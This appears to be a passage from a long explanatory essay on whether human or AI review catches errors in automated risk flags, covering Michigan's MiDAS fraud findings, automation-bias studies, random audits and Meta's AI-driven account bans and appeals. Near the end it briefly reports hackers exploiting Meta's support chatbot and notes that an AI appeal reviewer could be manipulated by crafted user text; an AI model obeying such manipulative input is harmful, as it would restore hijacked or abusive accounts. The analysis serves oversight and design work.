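Appeals can also be too numerous for any staff to read. The CFPB received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit reporting in the 18 months to June 2025 (*Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, 2025). McKenna compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word (*How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, 2026). Orrick reports that the CFPB partly blames credit repair companies and people who use AI to send "duplicative and spurious" complaints. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes firms that charge a subscription and use bots to get accurate but negative entries erased.

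Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI tools make appealing so easy that all 700 rightly flagged people do it, while the wrongly flagged appeal as rarely as before. Reviewers now face 730 appeals instead of 44. They wrongly clear 70 people instead of one or two, and the reversal rate drops from 58% to 13%, although neither the flags nor the reviewers have changed. At $50 a review, correcting one wrong flag costs about $1,500 instead of $92.

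But a copied letter doesn't prove that a claim is false. Honest people use templates too, and AI can help a wrongly flagged person who struggles to write a formal complaint. Sorting appeals by their evidence makes more sense than sorting them by their wording. Software could merge duplicates and ask each person for a supporting document, and reviewers could then concentrate on those who send one. Filters also need checking, because the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' systems for spotting third-party complaints were too broad and dismissed legitimate ones. The postcard that TransUnion sent Sheppard may have resulted from a similar mistake.

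The CFPB now tells people to finish disputing an entry with the credit bureaus before complaining to the CFPB. This is reasonable only if the bureaus can tell who has already done so. About 90% of people in the CFPB data said they had, but in 2024 and early 2025 Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian usually reported more prior disputes than the complainants did. A dated receipt for every dispute would settle most of these disagreements cheaply.

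Careful review costs money even without a flood of disputes. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 for disputes covering 38 million items. Had those workers handled every item, they would have had about half a minute for each. Gatekeepers can save effort by reviewing high-stakes disputes more closely than minor ones. Software might fix a misspelled address, while a person examines a debt that could make someone lose a home. Stewart likewise proposes the fullest access to evidence for decisions about credit, jobs, housing and healthcare, and much less for recommendations and advertising.

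A gatekeeper can also reduce the harm of a slow review by granting limited access until it ends. While checking a disputed record, a lender might offer a small credit limit, or a doctor might prescribe a few days' medicine. This access should depend on some initial evidence of a mistake, because granting it automatically would give rightly flagged people a strong reason to appeal too. Interim access is much harder to arrange for someone on the no-fly list, where a single flight could be enough to do the harm that officials fear, so a firm deadline for the review matters more there.

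## Does human review catch a machine's mistakes?

A reviewer can check an automated flag before it takes effect, when someone appeals, or in an audit of flags that nobody appealed. An early check can stop a mistake before it does harm, but the reviewer usually has only the file that produced the flag. On appeal, the flagged person can add what the file lacks, such as the diagnosis that explains a long list of prescribers, but most wrongly flagged people may never appeal. An audit can find their flags and measure how common mistakes are, though the harm may have happened months earlier.

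An early check also misses any flag that the system doesn't send to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that in public services, appointing competent reviewers isn't enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. For instance, if software passes on only the flags it rates as uncertain, mistaken flags with high confidence ratings take effect without review.

According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's output, is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI. In Michigan, a person had reviewed more than a third of the unemployment fraud findings that the state later re-examined, and the state reversed nearly half of the findings a person had reviewed.

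### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS compared the weeks in which someone drew benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter.

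Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. The software averages this to about $462 a week, so she seems to have been working while claiming benefits.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account or last known address. It searched claims up to six years old, so many of these people had long since stopped receiving benefits. If someone didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software recorded intentional fraud. It also did so if they ticked "I needed the money" to explain their claim, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

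The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take the money from tax refunds and wages. In Patti Jo Cahoo's case, a staff member looked at her file and opened the fraud case. Cahoo says she never saw the questionnaire, and a year later the agency found her guilty of fraud because she hadn't answered it. It told her to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380.

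The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after claimants sued. It then reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
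|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the fraud findings. The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS therefore often detected a real problem but wrongly labeled it fraud, which the software had no means of judging.

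The cases that reached investigators may have been stronger to begin with, so the table doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate. The later reviewers also reversed every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, which probably accounts for many of the errors in the computer's 85% rate. Nor are the two groups clearly separated. During the litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from what the plaintiffs called auto-adjudication, presumably a narrower definition than the table's.

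The 44% is more revealing because it shows how often a finding could get past an investigator and still fail the agency's own later check. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the software. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who sees an even $462 a week has to ask the employer to find out that the woman earned nothing after week six. Sometimes the file was also incomplete because the software had trouble importing data, as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports.

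Appeals worked much better for the people who managed to file one. State auditors found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). But appeals resolved just 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. People had 30 days to object, and many didn't hear of the accusation in time. There was also a backlog of more than 26,000 unemployment appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

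The agency settled the claimants' first lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to review the old findings, and by that August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action in the state courts took nearly nine years. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive money damages, the attorney general agreed to pay $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reports. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, and about 3,200 people were to share the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

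Cahoo's federal lawsuit achieved less. The district court refused to let the plaintiffs represent some 67,000 people, because their experiences differed too much. The appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices and could have appealed before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly made that procedure unlawful. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against the contractors after a settlement (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*).

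The state did have fraud to worry about. Bridge Michigan reports that the same agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Why people accept wrong advice

MiDAS investigators mostly lacked the information they needed, but experiments show that people also accept a machine's wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish two errors it can cause: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

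*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the results don't show how any real product performs. An error rate of 12 in 40 would be alarming in a medical device, but many risk flags are wrong more often.

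*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent pathology experiment, found a much smaller effect. Medical experts first judged whether the tumour cells in a sample were above a 25% threshold, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. In 29, the AI estimate led them to correct a mistake. The 7% understates how easily wrong advice misleads people, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

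Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the output easy to check, and can otherwise increase it.

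*AI Consilium* also covers trials with language models. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but the combination wasn't automatically better than the AI alone. Reviewers can therefore make a good system worse by overruling it when it's right. They are most likely to help when they know things the machine doesn't.

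Policies often require human review on the assumption that it works. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for errors to frontline staff. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

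### When reviewers do better

Green's conclusion fits MiDAS well, but experienced staff doing their own jobs have sometimes been much better at catching a machine's mistakes than the people in laboratory experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. This is a small set of studies, though, and the mammogram experiment showed that experts can have automation bias too.

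*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test in a real workplace. The researchers built two equally accurate models to score applicants to a selective American university. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. A more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed a lot.

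So these officers weren't passing arbitrary differences between models on to applicants. Besides the score, they had essays, recommendation letters and details of each applicant's background. The experiment can't show that they caught mistakes, because admissions have no single right answer, and they may have paid little attention to the score. The score was also only a guide to which files deserved a closer look, and no applicant was refused because of it alone.

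Child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide better evidence that staff can spot errors. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Research summarised by Lee and colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study, their judgment narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

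Human discretion can also do harm. When Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have, while others used the extra information badly.

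Independent information is therefore the condition with the strongest support, though it doesn't guarantee a good decision. The hotline workers and admissions officers had it, and the MiDAS investigators often didn't. An experiment shows why it matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People handled misspelt numbers correctly 82% of the time, but mistakes from misapplying a rule only 31% of the time. Spreading wages over 13 weeks also misapplies a rule. Each figure looks normal, so a reviewer has to know why the method is wrong.

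According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance. This takes little effort, but it works only if reviewers don't already know the answer. Reviewers who receive only flagged files know that the system flagged every one as risky. A gatekeeper can prevent this by mixing in some unflagged files.

The evidence that time affects reviewers' accuracy is weaker than one might expect. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the simple correlation was close to zero. Time probably matters more when checking means phoning an employer than when everything is on the screen. A reviewer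 with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, which rules out most phone calls. Green also complains about reviewers' tight schedules in comments on bans from Google's email service, quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the machine without much extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was similar and, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%). For risk flags, similar accuracy wouldn't make up for the extra missed errors if a missed false positive costs someone their income.

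Choosing the right reviewers may matter more than paying them for accuracy. In the experiment, a bonus for the best performers made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Better software can also make reviewers perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI and seemed to stop paying attention when they had a good one.

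### Who gets the blame

Even a reviewer who suspects that a flag is wrong may have good personal reasons to leave it alone. Her name is on the decision if she clears someone who then commits fraud or an attack, but usually nobody finds out if she keeps a wrong flag.

Take the screen from the first section, in which 14% of flagged people are true cases, and suppose that clearing a dangerous person does three times as much harm as keeping a wrong flag. If the harm from one wrong flag is 1, then for an average flagged person:

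expected harm from clearing = 0.14 × 3 = 0.42

expected harm from keeping the flag = 0.86 × 1 = 0.86

Without other evidence, the reviewer should clear the person. Now suppose her managers blame her in proportion to the harm, but learn of every dangerous person she clears and only 2% of the wrong flags she keeps. Her expected blame is still 0.42 for clearing, but only about 0.02 for keeping the flag. To protect herself, she should clear people only when the chance that they are dangerous is below about 0.7%, rather than the 25% cutoff that minimises harm.

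Workplace rules can add to this pressure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, software that recommends decisions on welfare claims. Caseworkers officially have the final say, but the study reports comments from someone at a civil society organisation that caseworkers may be short of time, and that disagreeing with Avola can mean writing a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The study presents this as a way the safeguard could fail and doesn't measure how often it does. One remedy would be to require reasons for agreeing with the software too, so that agreeing isn't less work.

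The pressure sometimes favours dropping flags. Before MiDAS, Michigan's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh. Their reluctance had been a safeguard, but one of the agency's contractors recommended automation partly to overcome it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling the system not harm a reviewer's career. That would require managers to judge a clearance by the evidence available at the time, even if it turns out badly. A reviewer also has less to fear when she has options besides clearing or refusing. In the Veterans Health Administration's STORM reviews, for example, a high score leads a team to look for ways to make treatment safer.

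### Auditing flags at random

Managers can also use random audits to make wrongly kept flags easier to find. The gatekeeper draws a random sample of all flags in force and has someone investigate each one afresh. Because nobody has to complain first, the sample includes flags on people who don't know about them or have given up.

Suppose auditors check 400 flags and find that 40, or 10%, are wrong. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives:

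margin = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.03

The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, or 3,500 to 6,500 wrong flags if the gatekeeper has 50,000 in force. The margin would be almost the same with five million flags, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the database. Halving the margin would take 1,600 checks. The margin also widens quickly for smaller groups. If only 40 of the 400 people are over 65, it is about nine points for them, so an auditor worried about a particular group has to sample more of its members.

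Michigan could have estimated its system's error rate early with one such audit. If 70% of its early findings were wrong, as in the later review, checking 400 of them in the first few months would have given an estimate of about 65% to 75%. The agency instead ran the system for almost two years and then had to re-examine more than 62,000 cases.

This works only if the auditors can recognise a wrong flag. Auditors who reread the same file under the same rules, as MiDAS investigators did, would report too low an error rate. They should collect new evidence, contact the person where secrecy allows it, and not see what the first reviewer decided. The gatekeeper can test them by planting some flags it already knows are wrong. If the auditors catch 35 of 50 (70%), a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of about 14%, provided the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

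### Letting some people in on trial

An audit can establish whether a debt belongs to someone else or whether a claimant earned wages in a given week, but not whether a refused borrower would have repaid, because the borrower never got the loan. This problem is called censored feedback, and the direct way to address it is to admit a few of the refused people and see what they do.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. It offers $500 loans to 400 randomly chosen people just above that cutoff, and 60 of them, or 15%, fail to repay. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true rate for this group is probably below 19%, and the lender has been refusing people it should have accepted. If it recovers nothing from the defaulters, it loses $30,000. A platform could run a similar test by restoring some closed accounts with a daily limit on messages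 or payments.

Chien and colleagues warn that people approved at random for a loan may end up with worse credit, and those selected at random for medical testing may have tests they didn't need. A fair trial of random approval therefore needs consent, small stakes and some protection for participants if it goes badly. The lender in the example could agree not to report defaults on randomly approved loans to the credit bureaus. It shouldn't refuse people at random to see what they lose. Lee and colleagues ruled out a similar design, deliberately showing admissions officers worse scores, because it would have harmed applicants.

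Letting flagged people through as a test is unacceptable when one failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Officials can't let randomly chosen people from the no-fly list fly. They would also learn little from it, because even if 1,000 of them flew without incident, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, far more than any airline would tolerate. Officials can move someone to a less restrictive list that requires extra searches, but only after reviewing the evidence about that person. Similarly, a doctor shouldn't give opioids to randomly chosen patients with high risk scores to test the score, but she can prescribe them to patients who need them, monitor those patients closely and record the outcomes.

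### What a reviewer's record should show

Beside each stage of a case, MiDAS displayed the name of the person who had moved the case forward, or the word "batch" if the software had done it. A name showed that somebody had changed the file, but not that they had considered whether the claimant was guilty.

A useful record of a review would show what evidence the reviewer looked at besides the flag and the data behind it, and whether anyone had contacted the flagged person. It would include the reviewer's own judgment, time-stamped to prove they made it before seeing the score, and their reasons for the final decision, even when they agreed with the machine. It should also name whoever had the authority to overrule the flag and give the time spent on the case, since a reviewer who confirms a fraud finding in 20 seconds can't have checked the person's wages.

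The gatekeeper also needs totals for each reviewer and each type of flag. A low rate of overruling can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the flags are good, so the gatekeeper has to compare it with the results of a random audit. Suppose reviewers correctly overrule one flag in 100, and an audit finds that 10% of the 99 they kept are wrong. About 11 of the original 100 flags were then wrong, and the reviewers caught one of them.

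## What happens when AI both bans accounts and hears the appeals?

Michigan had investigators look at some of its software's fraud findings, but an online platform can use software to flag an account, close it and reject the owner's appeal without involving a person. Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, notified her that it had marked their accounts for deletion. The accounts had nearly a million followers, and Meta accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells her story from a New York Times report and describes the appeal as automated.

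### How an account gets banned

Platforms screen posts and behaviour with classifiers, programs trained to sort things into categories such as "scam" and "not scam". Reports from other users can also start a review. Meta's procedure after that is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, has asked about it. The board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two routes to a permanent ban.

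The slower route to a ban is through strikes. When Meta removes a post, it may also put a strike on the account, though usually not if the post is more than 90 days old (four years for more severe violations). The first strike normally brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta bans an account that reaches a set number of ordinary strikes, or a separate number of severe ones. Each strike expires after a year.

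The faster route takes a single violation if it's severe enough, such as sexual exploitation of children, a credible threat of violence or some dealing in high-risk drugs. The violation needn't be a post. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that Meta banned after a human reviewed it in February 2026. Its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name included a racial slur, but it had posted nothing else.

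So a ban, unlike a strike, has no expiry date. Banned users can't regain access through good behaviour either, because Meta forbids them to open a new account and may close others linked to them. Meta therefore never sees how they would behave now, which is the problem of censored feedback again.

The damage also depends on what else uses the same login. Sharma (2026) explains in *A Google account ban just went viral* that someone who loses a Google account can lose their email, their photos and the means to reset passwords elsewhere. Trouble in one service can also spread to others. The developer Ed Andersen wrote in November that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising account, and his YouTube channel then lost its place in the programme that pays creators.

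### The wrongful bans of 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would move enforcement to more advanced AI wherever the AI consistently did better than existing methods. By June, the new large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the change should save billions of dollars, though Meta denies that this is the motive.

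Meta says its new language models weren't responsible for what happened to Hanson. A spokesman told the New York Times that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper had asked about. These were also AI tools, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, so the mistakes were still automated.

In another case, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn. Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times stepped in. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. The group behind the petition also offers account recovery, so it has an interest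 in the matter.

Other companies' mistakes had different causes. In July, Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported that the bug had wrongly banned perhaps around 8,200 accounts on the chat platform. In late November, Google disabled the account of a developer called Noah while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Other developers took this to mean that they could lose their email for breaking an AI product's rules. Google replied that its automated defences against hijacking had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It said it normally responds to misuse of an AI product by warning the user and then disabling only that product.

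On October 17, Meta also mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, but the next day he wrote that security systems had detected an AI tool, Claude, reading profiles and posts.

None of these companies has traced a ban to a language model's error. But the explanations all come from the companies, and employees have complained that Meta's new models also block or hide harmless posts. The cases are better evidence against automatic bans with no working appeal than against language models in particular.

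### What "13% fewer errors" means

Meta's main defence is that its new tools make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the figures come from tests, run since March, of how well the models enforce content policies.

The 13% is a relative reduction in mistakes. If human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, the models get 8.7% wrong. This is an improvement, but if cheaper reviews led Meta to make 15% more decisions, it would make about as many mistakes as before. An average over all kinds of content is also weak evidence about the rare decisions that end in an immediate ban. Meta reports much better results from early tests in one severe category, adult sexual solicitation, where its AI found twice as much as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

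Meta (2026) reported on December 4 that it had taken down more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, that would be more than 18,000 accounts, but we can't tell the actual error rate from the total. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta often cites such totals but hasn't published measures of how well its enforcement works.

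### The Oversight Board's first ban case

On June 4, 2026, the Board decided its first case on a permanent ban, which Meta itself had referred. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist told the Board that he had also stalked her offline. She got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. When she first went to them, Meta removed a sexual insult but missed the threats. She had to go to them again before Meta found the threats and banned him.

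The Board upheld the ban. It found credible threats to shoot someone and no sign that they were figurative. The user had also ignored repeated warnings. Meta had restricted his account ten times in the previous year, seven of them for 30 days, and he was already close to the strike limit.

But those restrictions had only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it suspends Facebook accounts for limited periods but never Instagram accounts, for which the next penalty after losing live video is losing the account. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them don't. The Board proposed penalties between losing live video and losing the account, such as making an account read-only for a set time. For the most serious violations, it wanted Meta to consider a long but temporary suspension when there were mitigating circumstances.

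Mistaken suspensions would also do less harm if they were time-limited, a benefit the Board didn't discuss. Someone wrongly suspended for 30 days gets the account back even if every appeal fails, and in read-only mode they could presumably still reach their photos and contacts. For a user who really has threatened to kill someone, 30 days may be far too short, so this benefit doesn't justify abolishing permanent bans.

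The Board thought Meta had left the journalist in danger and, by reacting late, had given the user fewer chances to change his behaviour. Meta's published rules were also scattered and contradictory. One page set the threshold for a 30-day posting restriction at five strikes, and another set it at ten.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation material when they had never posted any, or that strangers had hijacked their accounts. Others said they couldn't appeal or were refused within moments. These people chose to write in, so we can't tell from their comments how common wrongful bans are, and some may not have been telling the truth. But the same complaints came from many countries, and Rodney's case shows that a hijacking and a false accusation can happen together.

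The Board set out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

1. Publish clear rules on what leads to a ban, including the thresholds for strikes.
2. Give banned users detailed reasons, which they can still read after losing the account, and tell them what part automation played.
3. Share information between platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Let users explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
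5. Publish figures on bans, separating immediate bans from those that result from strikes.

The third principle could create new sticky flags. It is justified in part because the man who threatened the journalist kept posting elsewhere, though to a smaller audience. But the Board's outline sets no expiry date for shared information and doesn't require anyone to pass on corrections. Platforms already coordinate on child safety, where a false accusation like the one against Rodney would do great harm if it spread.

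The fifth principle also has a gap. The figures the Board lists include bans made after government requests and bans referred to the police, but not appeals or reinstatements. A platform could publish everything on the list without revealing how often it had restored an account.

AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026) reports that Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban. Meta had little else to do, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. The Board expects to make some in later cases. After the decision, the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed Meta's implementation as "upcoming".

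On December 2 the Board announced a second case, about the Iron Guard profile picture. Meta referred that one too, and the user hadn't appealed to the company. Neither case involves a user who says they did nothing wrong, though most of the 750 comments were about such users. In June the Board's charter still didn't let it hear their appeals.

### Who decides an appeal at Meta?

Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will make the final decision on appeals against bans, but users describe a different process. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she couldn't appeal again. She never learned which rule she had supposedly broken, and the only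 replies she got from Meta came from chatbots.

A person could reject an appeal within minutes, but could hardly review 20 years of posts carefully in that time. Alternatively, software may screen out most appeals and leave people to decide only the rest. Meta could settle the question by telling each user whether a person had looked at their case, as the Board's second principle would require.

Some people do reach a human. Noah's post about his ban reached millions, and someone at Google DeepMind publicly promised to fix the problem. Rodney had the attention of the New York Times, and the threatened journalist had friends at Meta. During Brazil's presidential election, after a court had intervened, Meta said its measures included human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Fast human review is evidently possible for a few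 users whom the company can't ignore.

### Can a second model correct the first?

The Board wrote that an appeal isn't effective if the platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". SMEX, a digital rights organisation, wants Meta to stop human reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, as the Board had already recommended in October 2025. If the same model banned accounts and decided the appeals, every appeal would break that rule.

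Using a different model may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people appeal to a second model which, in tests on ordinary accounts, wrongly condemns 10% of harmless users. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, 100 of the 1,000 stay banned. Now suppose half of the first model's mistakes came from a blind spot that the second model shares:

still banned = 500 + 10% × 500 = 550

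If the second model is a copy of the first and sees the same data, nearly all 1,000 stay banned. The test result is 10% in all three cases, so a platform can't tell from a model's general accuracy how well it will judge appeals. For the same reason, Meta's 13% isn't enough to decide whether its AI should hear appeals.

Models that learn from the same examples are likely to share blind spots. According to heise online, Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If hurried reviewers rejected appeals from people whose accounts had been hijacked, a model trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, which may repeat the same mistakes if it learns from the same decisions.

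AI reviewers, like human ones, benefit most from new information. Suppose a hijacker posts child exploitation material from a woman's account. A classifier may correctly flag the post even though she didn't post it, and a second model will produce the same result if it only re-examines the picture. The useful evidence is in the login records. Meta says one of its AI systems stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless alone. An AI reviewer with those records could clear the woman when a person without them couldn't. The user's own explanation is also new information, which is why the Board wants appeals to include one.

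A platform can test an AI reviewer the same way it can test human auditors, by planting bans already known to be wrong. This test makes the AI look better than it is if people missed the hardest cases, so the platform should also audit a random sample of the appeals the AI rejects.

### The case for an AI reviewer

For many users, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is no review. Meta's support assistant usually answers in under five seconds. The company's newer enforcement systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Someone who writes in a language that few of Meta's reviewers can read may well get a better review from a language model. An AI reviewer's decision also doesn't depend on whether the user knows someone at the company.

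Cost is a weaker argument for having AI hear appeals, at least at Meta. Suppose the company received a million appeals against bans every month, and a person earning $30 an hour spent ten minutes on each. That would cost $60 million a year, or about 0.03% of the $201 billion in revenue that Wallace reports for last year. Ten times as many appeals would still cost only 0.3%. The argument is stronger for a small platform with thin profits, and for any platform whose banned fraudsters use bots to file millions of appeals.

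The two kinds of review can also work together, if the AI may restore an account by itself but may not reject an appeal. Suppose 10,000 people appeal, 3,000 of them wrongly banned. The AI restores 60% of the wrongly banned and, by mistake, 5% of the others. That is 1,800 and 350 people, who get their accounts back within minutes. Human reviewers take the remaining 7,850 appeals and find 70% of the 1,200 wrong bans left among them:

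wrong bans reversed = 1,800 + 840 = 2,640, or 88%

The AI alone would have reversed 60%, and the human reviewers alone 70%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the cases the AI misses are likely to be harder for people too. The arrangement also saves little work, since people still handle almost four-fifths of the appeals.

The 350 mistaken restorations may be tolerable for accounts banned for spam, but not for threats or child exploitation. In those more serious cases, the AI could move the most convincing appeals to the front of the queue and let a person decide.

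Software that can restore accounts is also a target for attackers. In May hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, Constantin reports. An AI that reviews appeals by reading users' explanations would face similar attacks from people who write whatever text gets an account restored. A platform could limit the damage by letting the AI act only on evidence that a user can't type in, such as login records or a confirmed identity. But if hijackers have changed the phone number and email address on an account, its owner may struggle to confirm their identity and would still need a person's help.

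## What does the law require of automated gatekeepers?

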